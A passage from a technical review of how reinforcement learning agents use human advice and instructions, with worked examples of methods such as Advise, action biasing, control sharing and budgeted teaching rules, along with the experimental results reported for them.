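In simulation, 99 per cent of sessions finished learning a maze within 39 steps when the teacher gave both gestures and feedback, compared with 393 for feedback alone. On an object-sorting task, the figures were 103 and 503. In the maze, gestures still helped when the robot misread 30 per cent of them, but at 50 per cent they were worse than no gestures.

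The robot also had trouble when it had to learn from the environment reward alone. Many squares in the maze have two equally good moves, so the teacher may point east while the robot finds that north works and wrongly learns that the gesture means north. With gestures in half of the squares, the robot took up to 67,000 steps to learn the maze, compared with 25,000 without gestures. The confusion disappeared in a simplified maze with one best move per square, or when the teacher also gave feedback, which reduced the learning time to 113 steps.

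Najar and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot, using a small and a large version of Suay and Chernova's sorting task. Adding gestures to feedback cut the average session from 33 to 25 minutes in the small version. In the large version, it cut the average from 67 to 31 minutes and the number of signals the teacher sent by more than half. However, there were only four sessions in each condition, and the teacher was Najar, who knew exactly how the robot learned. The robot also learned the gestures by a simpler method, which works only if the teacher gives a gesture in every state. Since no robot was programmed with the gestures' meanings from the start, the results do not show how much time a fixed code would have saved.

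### Making one instruction cover many states

Even when the robot understands a gesture, the instructor has to repeat it in each new state. People usually give more general advice, such as that Mario should jump on enemies, without saying how far away the enemy has to be. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) applies such advice directly by linking an action to an object instead of a state. The agent tries the advised action near that object a set number of times, wherever the object is, then relies on its own experience.

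In a version of the Mario game, people advised the agent to jump to the right at Goombas, the game's walking mushrooms. The agent learned that this worked if the Goomba was to the right at a medium distance and failed if it was overhead. After 400 trials, an agent with the best advice from the experiment fell into about 16 per cent of the chasms it met, while an agent with no advice fell into 34 per cent. A typical participant's advice may have helped less. An agent with deliberately bad advice also ended at 34 per cent, so the bad advice did no lasting damage. When the researchers added warnings about what not to do, the total reward roughly doubled.

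Newtonian Action Advice spreads an instruction over time instead. Krening and Feigh compare it to pushing a child on roller skates, who keeps rolling until friction stops her. When the person says "right", the agent goes right at once and keeps going for a fixed number of steps, S. It stores "right" for each state it passes through, unless it already has an instruction for that state. After S steps it returns to its own learned policy, except in states with a stored instruction, where it follows the instruction. A new instruction replaces the old one.

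The designer sets S by multiplying the number of seconds an instruction should last by the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds and never going below half a second, because people would not notice such a brief effect. In their test game, the agent has to find an injured person and carry him to the exit of a building with a radiation leak. With S at 5, the agent needed only the instructions "down" and "right" to finish in ten steps on its first attempt. With S at 1, a person would have had to give each instruction five times.

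They then had 24 people, aged 18 to 62, train, in random order, this agent and a policy-shaping agent that learned from spoken praise and criticism. People found the Newtonian agent less frustrating, more intelligent and quicker to respond, and felt they understood better how it used what they said. They also finished training it sooner, and it earned more reward, although they spoke to both agents about equally often. In their comments, people attributed frustration mostly to feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated instructions and waiting for a reaction, and nobody mentioned the reward or the training time.

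The experiment cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the kind of signal. One agent recognised four words, while the other used software trained on film reviews to judge the tone of free-form speech. That software may have caused some of the frustration.

The agent never overrules a stored instruction, so it cannot improve on its teacher in any state where the teacher has given one. Krening and Feigh accept this limitation because they want the agent to do the task the way the person wants it done. A route that avoids the radiation takes 12 steps instead of 10 and scores 100 instead of 102, and an agent that pursued only the reward would eventually abandon that route. But if speed matters more than the person's preferences, the agent should be able to forget instructions.

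The persistent agents of Bignold and colleagues gradually forget advice. When an agent returns to a state where it has had advice, it follows that advice 80 per cent of the time at first, then less often with each episode until it relies on its own policy. The advice can also be a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", like the ones Maclin and Shavlik used in the 1990s.

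Rules can conflict, and few people can foresee how a new one will affect the rest. Bignold and colleagues use an existing method called ripple-down rules, which doesn't require anyone to understand the whole set. If the instructor disagrees with what the agent is about to do, the program shows the current state next to the state for which the instructor gave the earlier rule. The instructor names an action and a difference between the two states that justifies it, and the program adds the new rule as an exception to the old one.

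Retained advice improved learning and needed fewer interactions than advice that the agent used once and discarded. Rules worked about as well as retained advice for single states but needed far fewer interactions. Both findings come from simulated instructors, and the mountain car is an easy case for rules because "keep accelerating the way you are going" covers almost all of its 400 states. Rules were harder to write for a second test, in which a simulated car had to drive fast without hitting anything. It is easy to say when the car should turn, but not exactly how much at each speed.

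### Teaching the agent to follow advice first

*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) treats following advice as a skill that the agent can learn once and use in many tasks. The agent starts with simple practice tasks in which it earns a reward for following advice, such as moving in a given direction. This is much easier than solving a maze, so the agent learns it quickly.

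More abstract advice, such as a point to head for, is hard to learn in this way, so the agent learns it from simpler advice. A coach uses directions to guide it through practice tasks, while the program records which point the coach could have named at each moment. A second network then learns to produce the same actions when it receives only the point. For a new task, the coach guides the agent through some successful runs. In the distillation step, a final network learns to copy the actions from those runs without advice, so the agent can work alone.

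In a set of simulated mazes, the method needed about an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as much as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. Those figures include the supervision used in the practice phase, divided across four new mazes. But Watkins and colleagues count every reward as one unit of supervision, the same as a piece of advice, which is fair if a person has to provide each reward but very unfair to reinforcement learning if a program can calculate it. In mazes with a four-legged robot, reinforcement learning also did better in the end. After a million units of supervision it succeeded almost every time, while the distilled agent had levelled off at a lower success rate.

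The same paper tests corrections given after an attempt. The agent makes the attempt by itself, the coach reviews the recording and adds advice at several points, and the agent works out what it should have done at each step. This worked as well as live coaching or better in the two kinds of maze, but worse in BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and boxes.

Researchers at Berkeley also coached the agents in person, for half an hour per agent. In BabyAI, the coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents trained on half an hour of demonstrations. Demonstrations were impossible for the four-legged robot because it is too awkward for a person to control directly. Coaching it worked about as well as reinforcement learning with 3,000 more units of supervision. Each condition had only two or three runs, so these results are only suggestive.

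### Language models as interpreters

A large language model can already interpret ordinary sentences, so the agent no longer has to learn vocabulary through practice. If the learner is itself a language model, it can read a written hint directly. A language model can also convert what a person says into several forms. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system by Yu and colleagues that turns instructions and corrections into a reward function for a robot. *MIRA* (2026) lists other possible forms, including formal representations and structured goals.

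Some researchers replace the teacher with a language or vision-language model. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such models "virtual oracles" that give the agent instructions, such as to turn right or move forward, without anyone watching. This saves the person's time, but the agent then receives the model's knowledge of the task instead of the expert's.

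*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) combines the two roles. A person describes the task in plain English and can add a strategy. The model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, converts this into a program of if-then rules that recommends an action in each state. Someone watches the program run. If it fails, they describe what went wrong, also in plain English, and the model rewrites the program. The first version worked for the simplest task, walking to a goal square. The hardest task, in which the agent has to clear a blocked door, unlock it and fetch a box from the next room, took about six rounds of correction.

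The agent first learns from successful runs of the program, then practises by itself. When practice begins, it takes a random action a quarter of the time, follows the program a quarter of the time and otherwise uses its own estimates. As training goes on, it relies less on random actions and the program. In all three tasks with locked doors, the agent learned much faster than one without the rules, which earned almost no reward for most of the training.

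The translations were often flawed. Some programs sent the agent round in circles or had it alternate between the same few actions. In the paper's shortened program for unlocking a door, the rule for using the door comes before the rule for picking up the key and doesn't check that the agent has the key. An agent facing the locked door without the key would keep trying to open it, though during training its random actions would eventually move it away.

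To test how much such flaws matter, Kadkol and Wong replaced parts of a working program with random actions. They also changed the training so that the agent learned which states were promising without copying the program's actions. Randomising the step that opens the door made little difference, because an agent standing at a door soon opens it by accident. Randomising the search for the box did much more harm. The program alone then scored about 0.2, and the agent took nearly all of the training to reach about 0.9. An agent trained without any rules stayed near zero throughout.

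Kadkol and Wong say these programs require effectively no human effort, but a person watched each failure and explained it. They also did not measure how much that person's knowledge contributed. The written strategy was optional, and a model that had already learned that a locked door needs a key might have written much the same rules without it. An expert's instructions should help more with a task that the model's training barely covered, but none of the experiments tested such a task.

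## Building instructions into the learning algorithm

Once the agent has matched an instruction to an action, the learning algorithm has to use the instruction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards determine the value estimates, the estimates determine the policy, and the policy produces a decision at each step. An instruction can enter at any of these four points, and Najar and Chetouani classify methods by where it enters.

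Suppose an agent is in a state with three actions and estimates their values, Q, at 0.92, 0.41 and 0. It chooses by the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q, so its policy is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The instructor names action 2.

### Reward, value, policy or decision

The reward is the easiest thing to change. The program only has to add a bonus whenever the agent takes the named action, so this works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It is slow, however, because an agent that receives the instruction only as a bonus first has to pick action 2 by itself, which it does 30 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 1, a learning rate of 0.3 and estimates that already match the environment reward, the first bonus raises the estimate for action 2 from 0.41 to 0.71. A second brings it level with action 1, and a third puts it ahead. Added reward can also change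 the task. For example, the bonus raises the estimates for earlier actions that lead to this state, so the agent may learn to go round in circles collecting bonuses. After the instructor stops giving instructions, the inflated estimates remain until further experience corrects them.

An instruction can also raise the value estimate directly. For their simulated soccer players, Kuhlmann and colleagues added a constant to an action's value when a rule recommended it and subtracted a constant when a rule advised against it. In the example, adding 1 to action 2's value gives 1.41, so the agent immediately prefers that action. But the agent also uses its estimates to update those of earlier states. Suppose the action that leads to this state gives no reward and the discount factor is 0.75. Before the instruction, Q-learning would move that action's estimate towards 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69. After the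 instruction, it moves the estimate towards 0.75 × 1.41 = 1.06, as if the agent had come closer to the goal. Najar and Chetouani point out that adding an instruction to a value estimate can cause problems, because the estimate contains information about the distance to the goal and the instruction doesn't.

A fixed amount added to the value estimates works like an optimistic starting estimate that experience gradually cancels out, so the value estimates are a natural place for if-then rules written before training. Such rules can still backfire. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent playing a threat-free version of the game Kangaroo learned near-optimal policies by itself, but learned much less well after researchers gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up".

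A method that works on the policy changes the probabilities of the actions without changing the rewards or values. It can adjust the policy's own parameters, as Najar's gesture-reading robot did after each nod, or keep a separate model of what the instructor has said and combine it with the agent's own policy at every decision. The separate model remains after the instructor leaves, and the designer can phase it out as the agent gains experience.

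When an instruction applies to a single decision, the agent follows it once and stores only the resulting experience, as it did when told to put the tray in the oven. A wrong instruction therefore leaves behind only a record of its true result, but the instructor has to repeat a good one until the agent has learned its value. Where actions are continuous, the agent can blend its own choice with the instructor's. If the agent would turn 10 degrees, the instructor says 30 and the instructor's choice has three-quarters of the weight, the agent turns 25. According to *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), most interactive methods for deep networks still use advice only for the current state and then discard it.

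### Weighing the instructor against the agent

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compares several ways of combining the two sources. All of them use a weight, β, and a function, H(s, a), that scores action a in state s according to what the person has conveyed. In the example, H is 1 for action 2 and 0 for the others.

Value augmentation, which Knox and Stone call Q augmentation, replaces the estimates everywhere, both for choosing actions and for learning:

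Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

Action biasing uses the same sum only to choose:

action = the a with the highest Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)

When β is 1, the sums are 0.92, 1.41 and 0, so the agent takes action 2. When β is 0.4, they are 0.92, 0.81 and 0, so the agent takes action 1, as it would have without the instruction. If the agent applies the softmax rule to the sums instead of taking the highest, it chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13 when β is 1. Value augmentation leads to the same choice here as action biasing, but it also passes the extra value back to earlier states.

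Control sharing hands over the whole decision some of the time:

P(take the action with the highest H) = min(β, 1)

The agent takes the instructed action with probability β and otherwise follows its own policy. If that policy gives three actions probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the expert instructs action 2, then with β at 0.4 the new probabilities are 0.6 × (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) plus 0.4 for action 2, or (0.30, 0.58, 0.12). The instruction gets the same weight however far apart the agent's estimates for the actions are.

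Confidence-based arbitration needs no β. Najar's robot used it to choose between a gesture and what it had learned about the square. Here the agent follows whichever policy, its own or one representing the instructor, has the larger gap:

κ(s) = highest π(s, a) − second-highest π(s, a)

The agent's own gap is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. If its model of the instructor is (0.17, 0.67, 0.17), the model's gap is 0.50, and the agent takes action 2. If the model is nearly uniform, say (0.31, 0.38, 0.31), its gap is 0.07, and the agent keeps to its own policy.

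Knox and Stone tested the first three methods and reward shaping on the mountain car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. People had trained H beforehand by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks, with no clear winner between them, followed by value augmentation. Reward shaping helped on the mountain car but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at its best β. Knox and Stone conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with the updates. Their evidence comes from two small tasks and covers only evaluative feedback, and one of the authors trained the only model for cart pole.

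When the person teaches while the agent is learning instead of beforehand, one β for the whole task is too crude, so Knox and Stone raise it in parts of the task where the person has recently given feedback and let it fall elsewhere.

### Advise

β is hard to set because it has no meaning outside the algorithm. A designer may know that an instructor is right about 80 per cent of the time and still not know whether β should be 0.5 or 5. Advise, the algorithm Griffith and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*, uses the instructor's consistency, C, instead.

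Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for right-or-wrong labels. After each action, the instructor gives a label with probability L, called the likelihood. The instructor knows the best action, but noise reverses some labels, so each is correct with probability C, independently of the others. A label always refers to the action just taken, and each state has exactly one best action.

For every action in every state, the agent keeps Δ(s, a), the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. The feedback policy, π_F, is the probability that each action is the best one, given the labels:

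π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, b) over the other actions b)

Suppose that C, the probability that the instructor's feedback is correct, is 0.8, and that action 2 of three has received one "right". Action 2 scores 0.8, and actions 1 and 3 score 0.2 each. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of (0.17, 0.67, 0.17). *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses a shorter formula that gives the same probabilities, C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^−Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action a in state s. Each extra "right" therefore multiplies an action's odds by C / (1 − C). That factor is 4 when C is 0.8, about 1.2 when it is 0.55, and exactly 1 when it is 0.5, so an instructor who guesses has no effect. When C is below 0.5, a "right" counts against the action.

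The agent's own policy, π_R, comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent repeatedly draws a value for every action and counts how often each action has the highest value. The counts are fairly even when the agent has little experience and the distributions are wide, then concentrate on one action as it gains experience.

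Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

With a consistency of 0.8, the products are 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the final policy is (0.26, 0.63, 0.11). With a consistency of 0.55, it is (0.47, 0.34, 0.19), and action 1 remains the most probable. Multiplying is the optimal way to combine the two sources if they are independent. It also lets the agent override a mistaken label as it gains experience. If its own policy later becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the same "right" label at a consistency of 0.8 gives action 2 a probability of only 4 per cent.

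A reviewer of *Policy Shaping* thought it too strong to assume that people know only one best action. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise can also allow several, though feedback then has less effect. If only one action can be best, approving one also counts as rejecting the others. Without that assumption, each unlabelled action keeps a 0.5 probability of being good, and the policy in the example changes much less, ending at (0.42, 0.41, 0.17).

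An instruction fits the same mathematics. Let C now be the probability that the instructor names the best action, and suppose that a mistaken instructor is equally likely to name any of the others. If there are n actions, the instructor names action 2 with probability C when it is the best, and with probability (1 − C) / (n − 1) when another one is. In the example, these are 0.8 and 0.1. The products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.02, and the final policy is (0.16, 0.77, 0.06). The odds of the named action rise by a factor of

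C(n − 1) / (1 − C)

or 8 in this case, twice the effect of a "right" label with the same consistency. With eight actions the factor is 28. A label becomes worthless at a consistency of 0.5, but an instruction still helps as long as it is correct more often than one time in n.

The formula also shows that Advise is close to action biasing. Under the softmax rule, adding β to an action's value multiplies its odds by e^β. If β is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, action biasing gives exactly the same result as Advise with one "right" label at a consistency of 0.8. The main practical difference is that Advise calculates the weight from the labels, while in action biasing the designer must find it by trial and error.

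### How well Advise works

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had a five-by-five grid, two food pellets and a ghost. Frogger had a four-by-four grid, two cars and two water hazards. The instructor was a program that looked up the best action in each state from labels one researcher had made by hand. The researchers compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, each tuned for an instructor who labels every action correctly. They gave Advise the instructor's true consistency.

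The table gives the total reward over 300 games, relative to an agent without help and averaged over 500 runs. Zero means no improvement, and a negative figure means the feedback did harm. The first figure in each cell is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

| | L = 1, C = 1 | L = 1, C = 0.55 | L = 0.1, C = 1 | L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
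| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

(The published table prints the values of L and C for the two middle conditions the wrong way round. The text of the full paper and of a shorter version of *Policy Shaping* makes clear that the −2.87 belongs to the inconsistent instructor.)

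Advise had the highest score in six of the eight tests and never did appreciable harm. Action biasing did better in Pac-Man under moderate conditions. Control sharing suffered most from inconsistent labels because each label raised its weight by 1, enough to give the instructor full control, and the weight then took 1,000 steps to fade. An instructor who labelled every action and was right 55 per cent of the time therefore had almost permanent control.

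These settings depend on the task as well as the instructor. In a larger version of Frogger, with a six-by-six grid, four cars and 33,360 states, the other three methods had almost no effect, while Advise still learned faster than the unaided agent. Griffith and colleagues explain that the other methods' weights needed to start higher and fade more slowly. In Pac-Man, action biasing improved learning under moderate conditions when each label counted for 1,000 points. With an instructor consistency of only 0.55, the same setting severely harmed learning, and the best value was zero.

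Advise needs an estimate of C, the instructor's consistency. When the true consistency was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, the agent learned barely faster than one without help. An estimate of 1 sped up learning. With that estimate, a single "right" gives every other action a probability of zero, even if the label is mistaken, but the instructor labelled half of all actions, so correct labels soon outnumbered the mistakes. When feedback is rare, an early mistake could go uncorrected for a long time, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can then lead to a poor policy. Erskine and colleagues avoid guessing C by estimating each instructor's consistency during training.

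The tests leave out much of what makes people difficult to learn from. The simulated instructor always responded on time and made its errors at random. The researchers also added a small penalty to tied actions so that each state really had only one best action. A reviewer pointed out that expert trainers can be inconsistent on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, then only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the agent's own value estimates should take over once the early rewards stop.

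In at least one test, real people taught an agent better than expected, and better than a simulated instructor did. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people label recorded Pac-Man games, then gave the labels to an agent with its consistency parameter set to 0.7. On one board, the agent's average score over 1,000 games was 426 without help, 444 with the simulated instructor's labels and 462 with people's labels. On another board, the figures were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated instructor's labels were based on only one way to win, so they marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several ways to win.

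### Instructions for a neural network

Advise stores its counts in a table, which is little use to an agent that seldom sees the same state twice. Such an agent usually has a neural network for a policy and often trains it by policy gradient. After each attempt, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −Σ R(t) log π(a(t) | s(t))

where R(t) is the discounted reward that followed the action at step t. Actions followed by a high return become more likely.

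This calculation assumes that the agent drew its actions from its own policy. An action with a probability of 0.01 gets a large correction when the agent takes it, which is appropriate because the agent takes it only once in a hundred times. If an instructor makes the agent take it every time, the large correction occurs a hundred times too often. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, found that even proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more stable variant of the basic algorithm, failed to converge when an instructor overrode a few of its actions.

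One solution is to put the instruction inside the network. The network takes in the state and the instructor's advice, which is a probability for each action. It calculates its own policy from the state, multiplies this by the advice and rescales the result, as Advise does. The agent draws its action from this combined policy, which is also the policy the algorithm trains. When the instructor is silent, the advice is the same for every action and leaves the network's own policy unchanged.

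In the three-action example, a suggestion of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) gives (0.16, 0.77, 0.06), the same as an instruction with a consistency of 0.8. An order, (0, 1, 0), gives (0, 1, 0), so the probability of the named action is 1 whatever the network's weights are. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so that step produces no correction. The agent learns from the other steps of the attempt, where it chose its own actions and earned a higher return because of the instructor's guidance.

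Plisnier and colleagues tested this in a simulated building of five rooms, where the agent chose which door to head for. A simulated instructor gave orders at 5 per cent of the choices, about 1,000 times in 1,000 attempts. The instructed agent did better throughout than one that received the same number of punishments and approvals as extra reward. That second agent at first did no better than an agent with no help. In another test, 700 orders eventually led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 punishments. But an order carries more information than a punishment, so these results show the advantage of instructions as much as that of the network's design.

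The paper also describes a drawback of Q-learning's ability to learn from actions that somebody else picked. In one state, the agent can take a reward of 1 or move on to a second state, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives −10. A bad instructor always forces the action that gives −10. Q-learning values the second state by its best action, so it values moving on at 10, and the agent keeps moving on and receiving −10. SARSA and policy gradient learn from what actually happens, so the agent learns to take the reward of 1.

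Another way to train a network on instructions is to add a term to its loss. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, used

total loss = σ × (the agent's own loss) + (1 − σ) × [−log π(recommended action)]

and increased σ in stages, so that the agent began by imitating and ended by learning only from the reward. (They also added a term that encourages exploration.) Unlike an order in the directed policy gradient, this term changes the network at the very step where the instruction applies. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) describes a similar method with a vision-language model as the instructor. It applies the imitation term only when the model's suggestion differs from the action the agent already prefers, and drops the term altogether at a fixed point in training.

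### Choosing among the four

The best way to build instructions into the algorithm depends on how reliable the instructor is, which a designer may not know in advance. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) has the agent learn which method to use. At the start of each episode, the agent picks action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping or value augmentation, favouring the methods that have earned the most reward so far. After the episode, it updates the scores of all four, giving more weight to those that would probably have led to the same actions.

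In these experiments the instructor in effect named the best action. The results match Knox and Stone's ranking only when the instructor is fairly reliable. On cart pole, which has two actions, an instructor who gave an instruction at every step and was right half the time made all four methods worse than plain Q-learning, and control sharing did not converge. When errors were common, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the methods that work through rewards and values. But even a few errors badly harmed those other methods when each instruction counted for ten times as much.

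The adaptive method did best when ten volunteers trained a Pac-Man agent, and it chose action biasing most often for most of the training. On cart pole, the single methods were only slightly better than Q-learning, and the adaptive method used all four about equally. But it needs many attempts to tell the four apart. Each Pac-Man session ran for 30,000 episodes and took up to an hour and a half, which is feasible in a small game but would not be for most robots.

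Tholl and colleagues' comparison is more recent and uses PPO. Their agent defended a simulated computer network, with advice from another agent that had trained for 100 episodes. They tried four ways of using the advice, averaging ten runs of each:

| How the advice entered | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra reward for the recommended action | No noticeable improvement |
| Recommendation as an additional input | No noticeable improvement |
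| Masking (other actions made less likely) | Good from the start, then a drop as the mask faded |
| Imitation term in the loss | Reached the adviser's level by about episode 20, against 110 without advice |

Giving the agent the recommendation as an input failed because the agent never learned to connect it with the action it stood for. The directed policy gradient avoids this by multiplying the advice into the output, where its meaning is fixed. When the mask was gradually faded out, the score began at about 50 and dropped to about 40 before recovering, which suggests that the network had relied on the mask without learning the actions itself. The follow-up, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), combines masking with the imitation term to deal with this. Even the best method only saved time, since the unaided agent caught up by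 about episode 180.

The adviser in that study was a program that was always available and never late, so the figures are little evidence of how human advisers would do. But extra reward also performed poorly in Knox and Stone's tests of a different algorithm 13 years earlier. The policy is therefore the best place to start adding instructions, by multiplying probabilities as Advise does for a small task, or by using an imitation term or a directed policy gradient for a network. If the instructor's reliability is unknown, a Q-learning agent can carry out each instruction once and learn from the result. Extra reward makes sense mainly when the designer cannot change how the agent chooses actions, for instance because the training software accepts only rewards.

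## Deciding when to instruct, when to stop and what it saves

An instructor can watch the agent for only a limited time, and many of the instructions they could give would make no difference. The agent may already have been about to take the right action, or any action might have worked equally well. A designer can therefore treat the instructor's time as a budget and choose a rule for when to use it.

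### Five rules for spending a budget

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) tested four rules for deciding when to instruct if the instructor can name the best action only a fixed number of times. *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) added alternating advice. The instructor sees the state and the agent's actions but not the agent's estimates.

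| Rule | While the budget lasts, the instructor names an action |
|---|---|
| Early advising | At every step |
| Alternating advice | Once every m steps |
| Importance advising | When the choice of action matters enough |
| Mistake correcting | When the choice matters enough and the agent has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the choice matters enough and the instructor expects a wrong action |

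The last three rules need a measure of how much the choice matters. Torrey and Taylor define the importance of a state as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

where Q is the instructor's own estimate. Suppose that the kitchen robot is standing at the oven with the eggs in its hands. The best action, turning towards the bowl, is worth 0.1 and putting the eggs in the oven is worth −1, so the importance is 1.1. In front of an empty shelf, where the worst action only wastes time, the values might be 0.10 and 0.06, which gives 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the instructor speaks at the oven and stays silent at the shelf.

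This measure ignores how many of the actions are bad. If one action out of seven is worth 1 and the others 0, the importance is 1. It is also 1 if six actions are worth 1 and one is worth 0, even though an agent choosing at random would then pick a good action six times out of seven. Taylor and colleagues tried the variance of the values and their average distance from the mean, but both give the two states equal scores. In Pac-Man, neither did significantly better than the original measure. The highest value minus the average value would distinguish the two states, scoring the first 0.86 and the second 0.14.

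In both papers the instructor is a program that has already learned the task. For Pac-Man it had 1,000 instructions to give, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. An agent without help takes 400 to 800 games to learn. One kind of agent saw the game through 16 simple features and could reach about 2,600 points a game, while another used seven carefully designed features and could reach about 3,800.

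All the rules helped the 16-feature agent. Importance advising beat early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting, even though it predicted the agent's next move correctly only 79 per cent of the time. For the seven-feature agent, early advising made no significant difference, and mistake correcting was clearly the best rule. The 16-feature agent did best when the instructor used most of its allotted instructions in the first ten games, while mistake correcting worked best for the seven-feature agent when the instructions lasted about 100 games.

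These comparisons are biased towards the rules with a threshold, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each and reported the best. Importance advising with a threshold of 0 is the same as early advising, so the best of ten was unlikely to look worse than early advising. On the mountain car, with a budget of 100 instructions, predictions were right only about half the time, and predictive advising lost its advantage over importance advising.

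Taylor and colleagues then tested the rules in a small StarCraft battle, in which a soldier has to shoot a stronger enemy from behind a barrier. With only 50 instructions, mistake correcting was significantly better than every other rule, and the differences between early, alternating and importance advising were not significant. When a half-trained program gave the instructions, alternating advice did much worse. Many agents then learned to get themselves killed quickly, because they lost 0.3 points at every step and lost fewer points by dying fast than by wandering about.

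A good player is not necessarily a good instructor. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that, when choosing a program to give advice, it also matters how much its scores vary relative to their average.

Mistake correcting is the obvious choice if the agent can announce its next action and wait, which is easy in a turn-based task but awkward on a moving robot. A human instructor has no table of action values, so importance advising relies on the person's sense of which moments are dangerous.

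The budget also works badly with optimistic starting estimates, though these are a good way to explore without a person. If following an instruction brings no reward yet, the agent lowers its estimate for that action and chooses a different one the next time it is in that state. Torrey and Taylor used low starting estimates for this reason. A designer who adds an instructor after trying optimistic exploration should probably reset the estimates first.

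### Who decides when to interact

A budget limits the number of instructions, but the instructor still has to watch every step to decide when to give them. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) also measured how much the instructor had to watch. They used the seven-feature Pac-Man agent after it had practiced alone for 100 games, and the instructor was another trained program.

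In the first arrangement, the instructor watches constantly and corrects important mistakes. In the second, the agent decides when to ask. It may ask when its estimates suggest that the state is important, when those estimates are too close to choose between, or when the state is unlike any it has seen. In the third, the agent asks for attention in states it considers important, and the instructor decides whether to correct it. After giving an instruction, the instructor keeps watching until the agent no longer needs help.

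| Who decides | States the instructor had to assess | Games until the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 72,382 | 90 |
| Agent | 6,359 or fewer | Under 40 |
| Both | 64,711 | 140 |

(One sentence of the paper gives 50 games for the instructor's rule, but 50 is the difference between 140 and 90.)

The agent learned fastest when the instructor watched constantly. After 200 games it scored an average of 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next-best rule in the first test. When the agent and the instructor jointly decided when to instruct, the scores were about the same as with constant watching. The instructor assessed 11 per cent fewer states, but the training period was 56 per cent longer. At one second per state, a person would spend about 20 hours watching constantly, 18 hours under the joint arrangement and less than two hours responding only to the agent's requests.

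Which figure matters depends on the setting. A person in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so the useful saving is having to look up less often. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot is more interested in finishing early, and the joint arrangement would keep them there longer. The joint arrangement works better when the agent already knows something. When the agent had already practised for 300 games, the arrangement saved about 92,000 assessments and lasted only ten games longer than constant watching.

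That dependence on experience is a serious problem when the reward is sparse. Before the first reward, all the agent's estimates are equal, so an agent that asks for help in states it judges important will never ask, and one that asks when it is uncertain will ask everywhere. Amir and colleagues avoided this problem because their agent had practised first, in a game that gives points for every pellet. In a sparse task, the instructor probably has to decide when to instruct at first, and can let the agent ask for help once it has found the reward a few times.

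The importance rule also relies on some mistakes being very harmful. Amir and colleagues expect it to do poorly in tasks where the agent can reverse every move, such as mapping a new area, and think asking for advice in unfamiliar or uncertain states would work better there. Even in Pac-Man, asking in unfamiliar states became relatively more useful when the agent had practised without power pellets, the items that let it eat ghosts. That agent never learned to use the pellets by itself, but it improved quickly with advice.

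### Withdrawing the instructor

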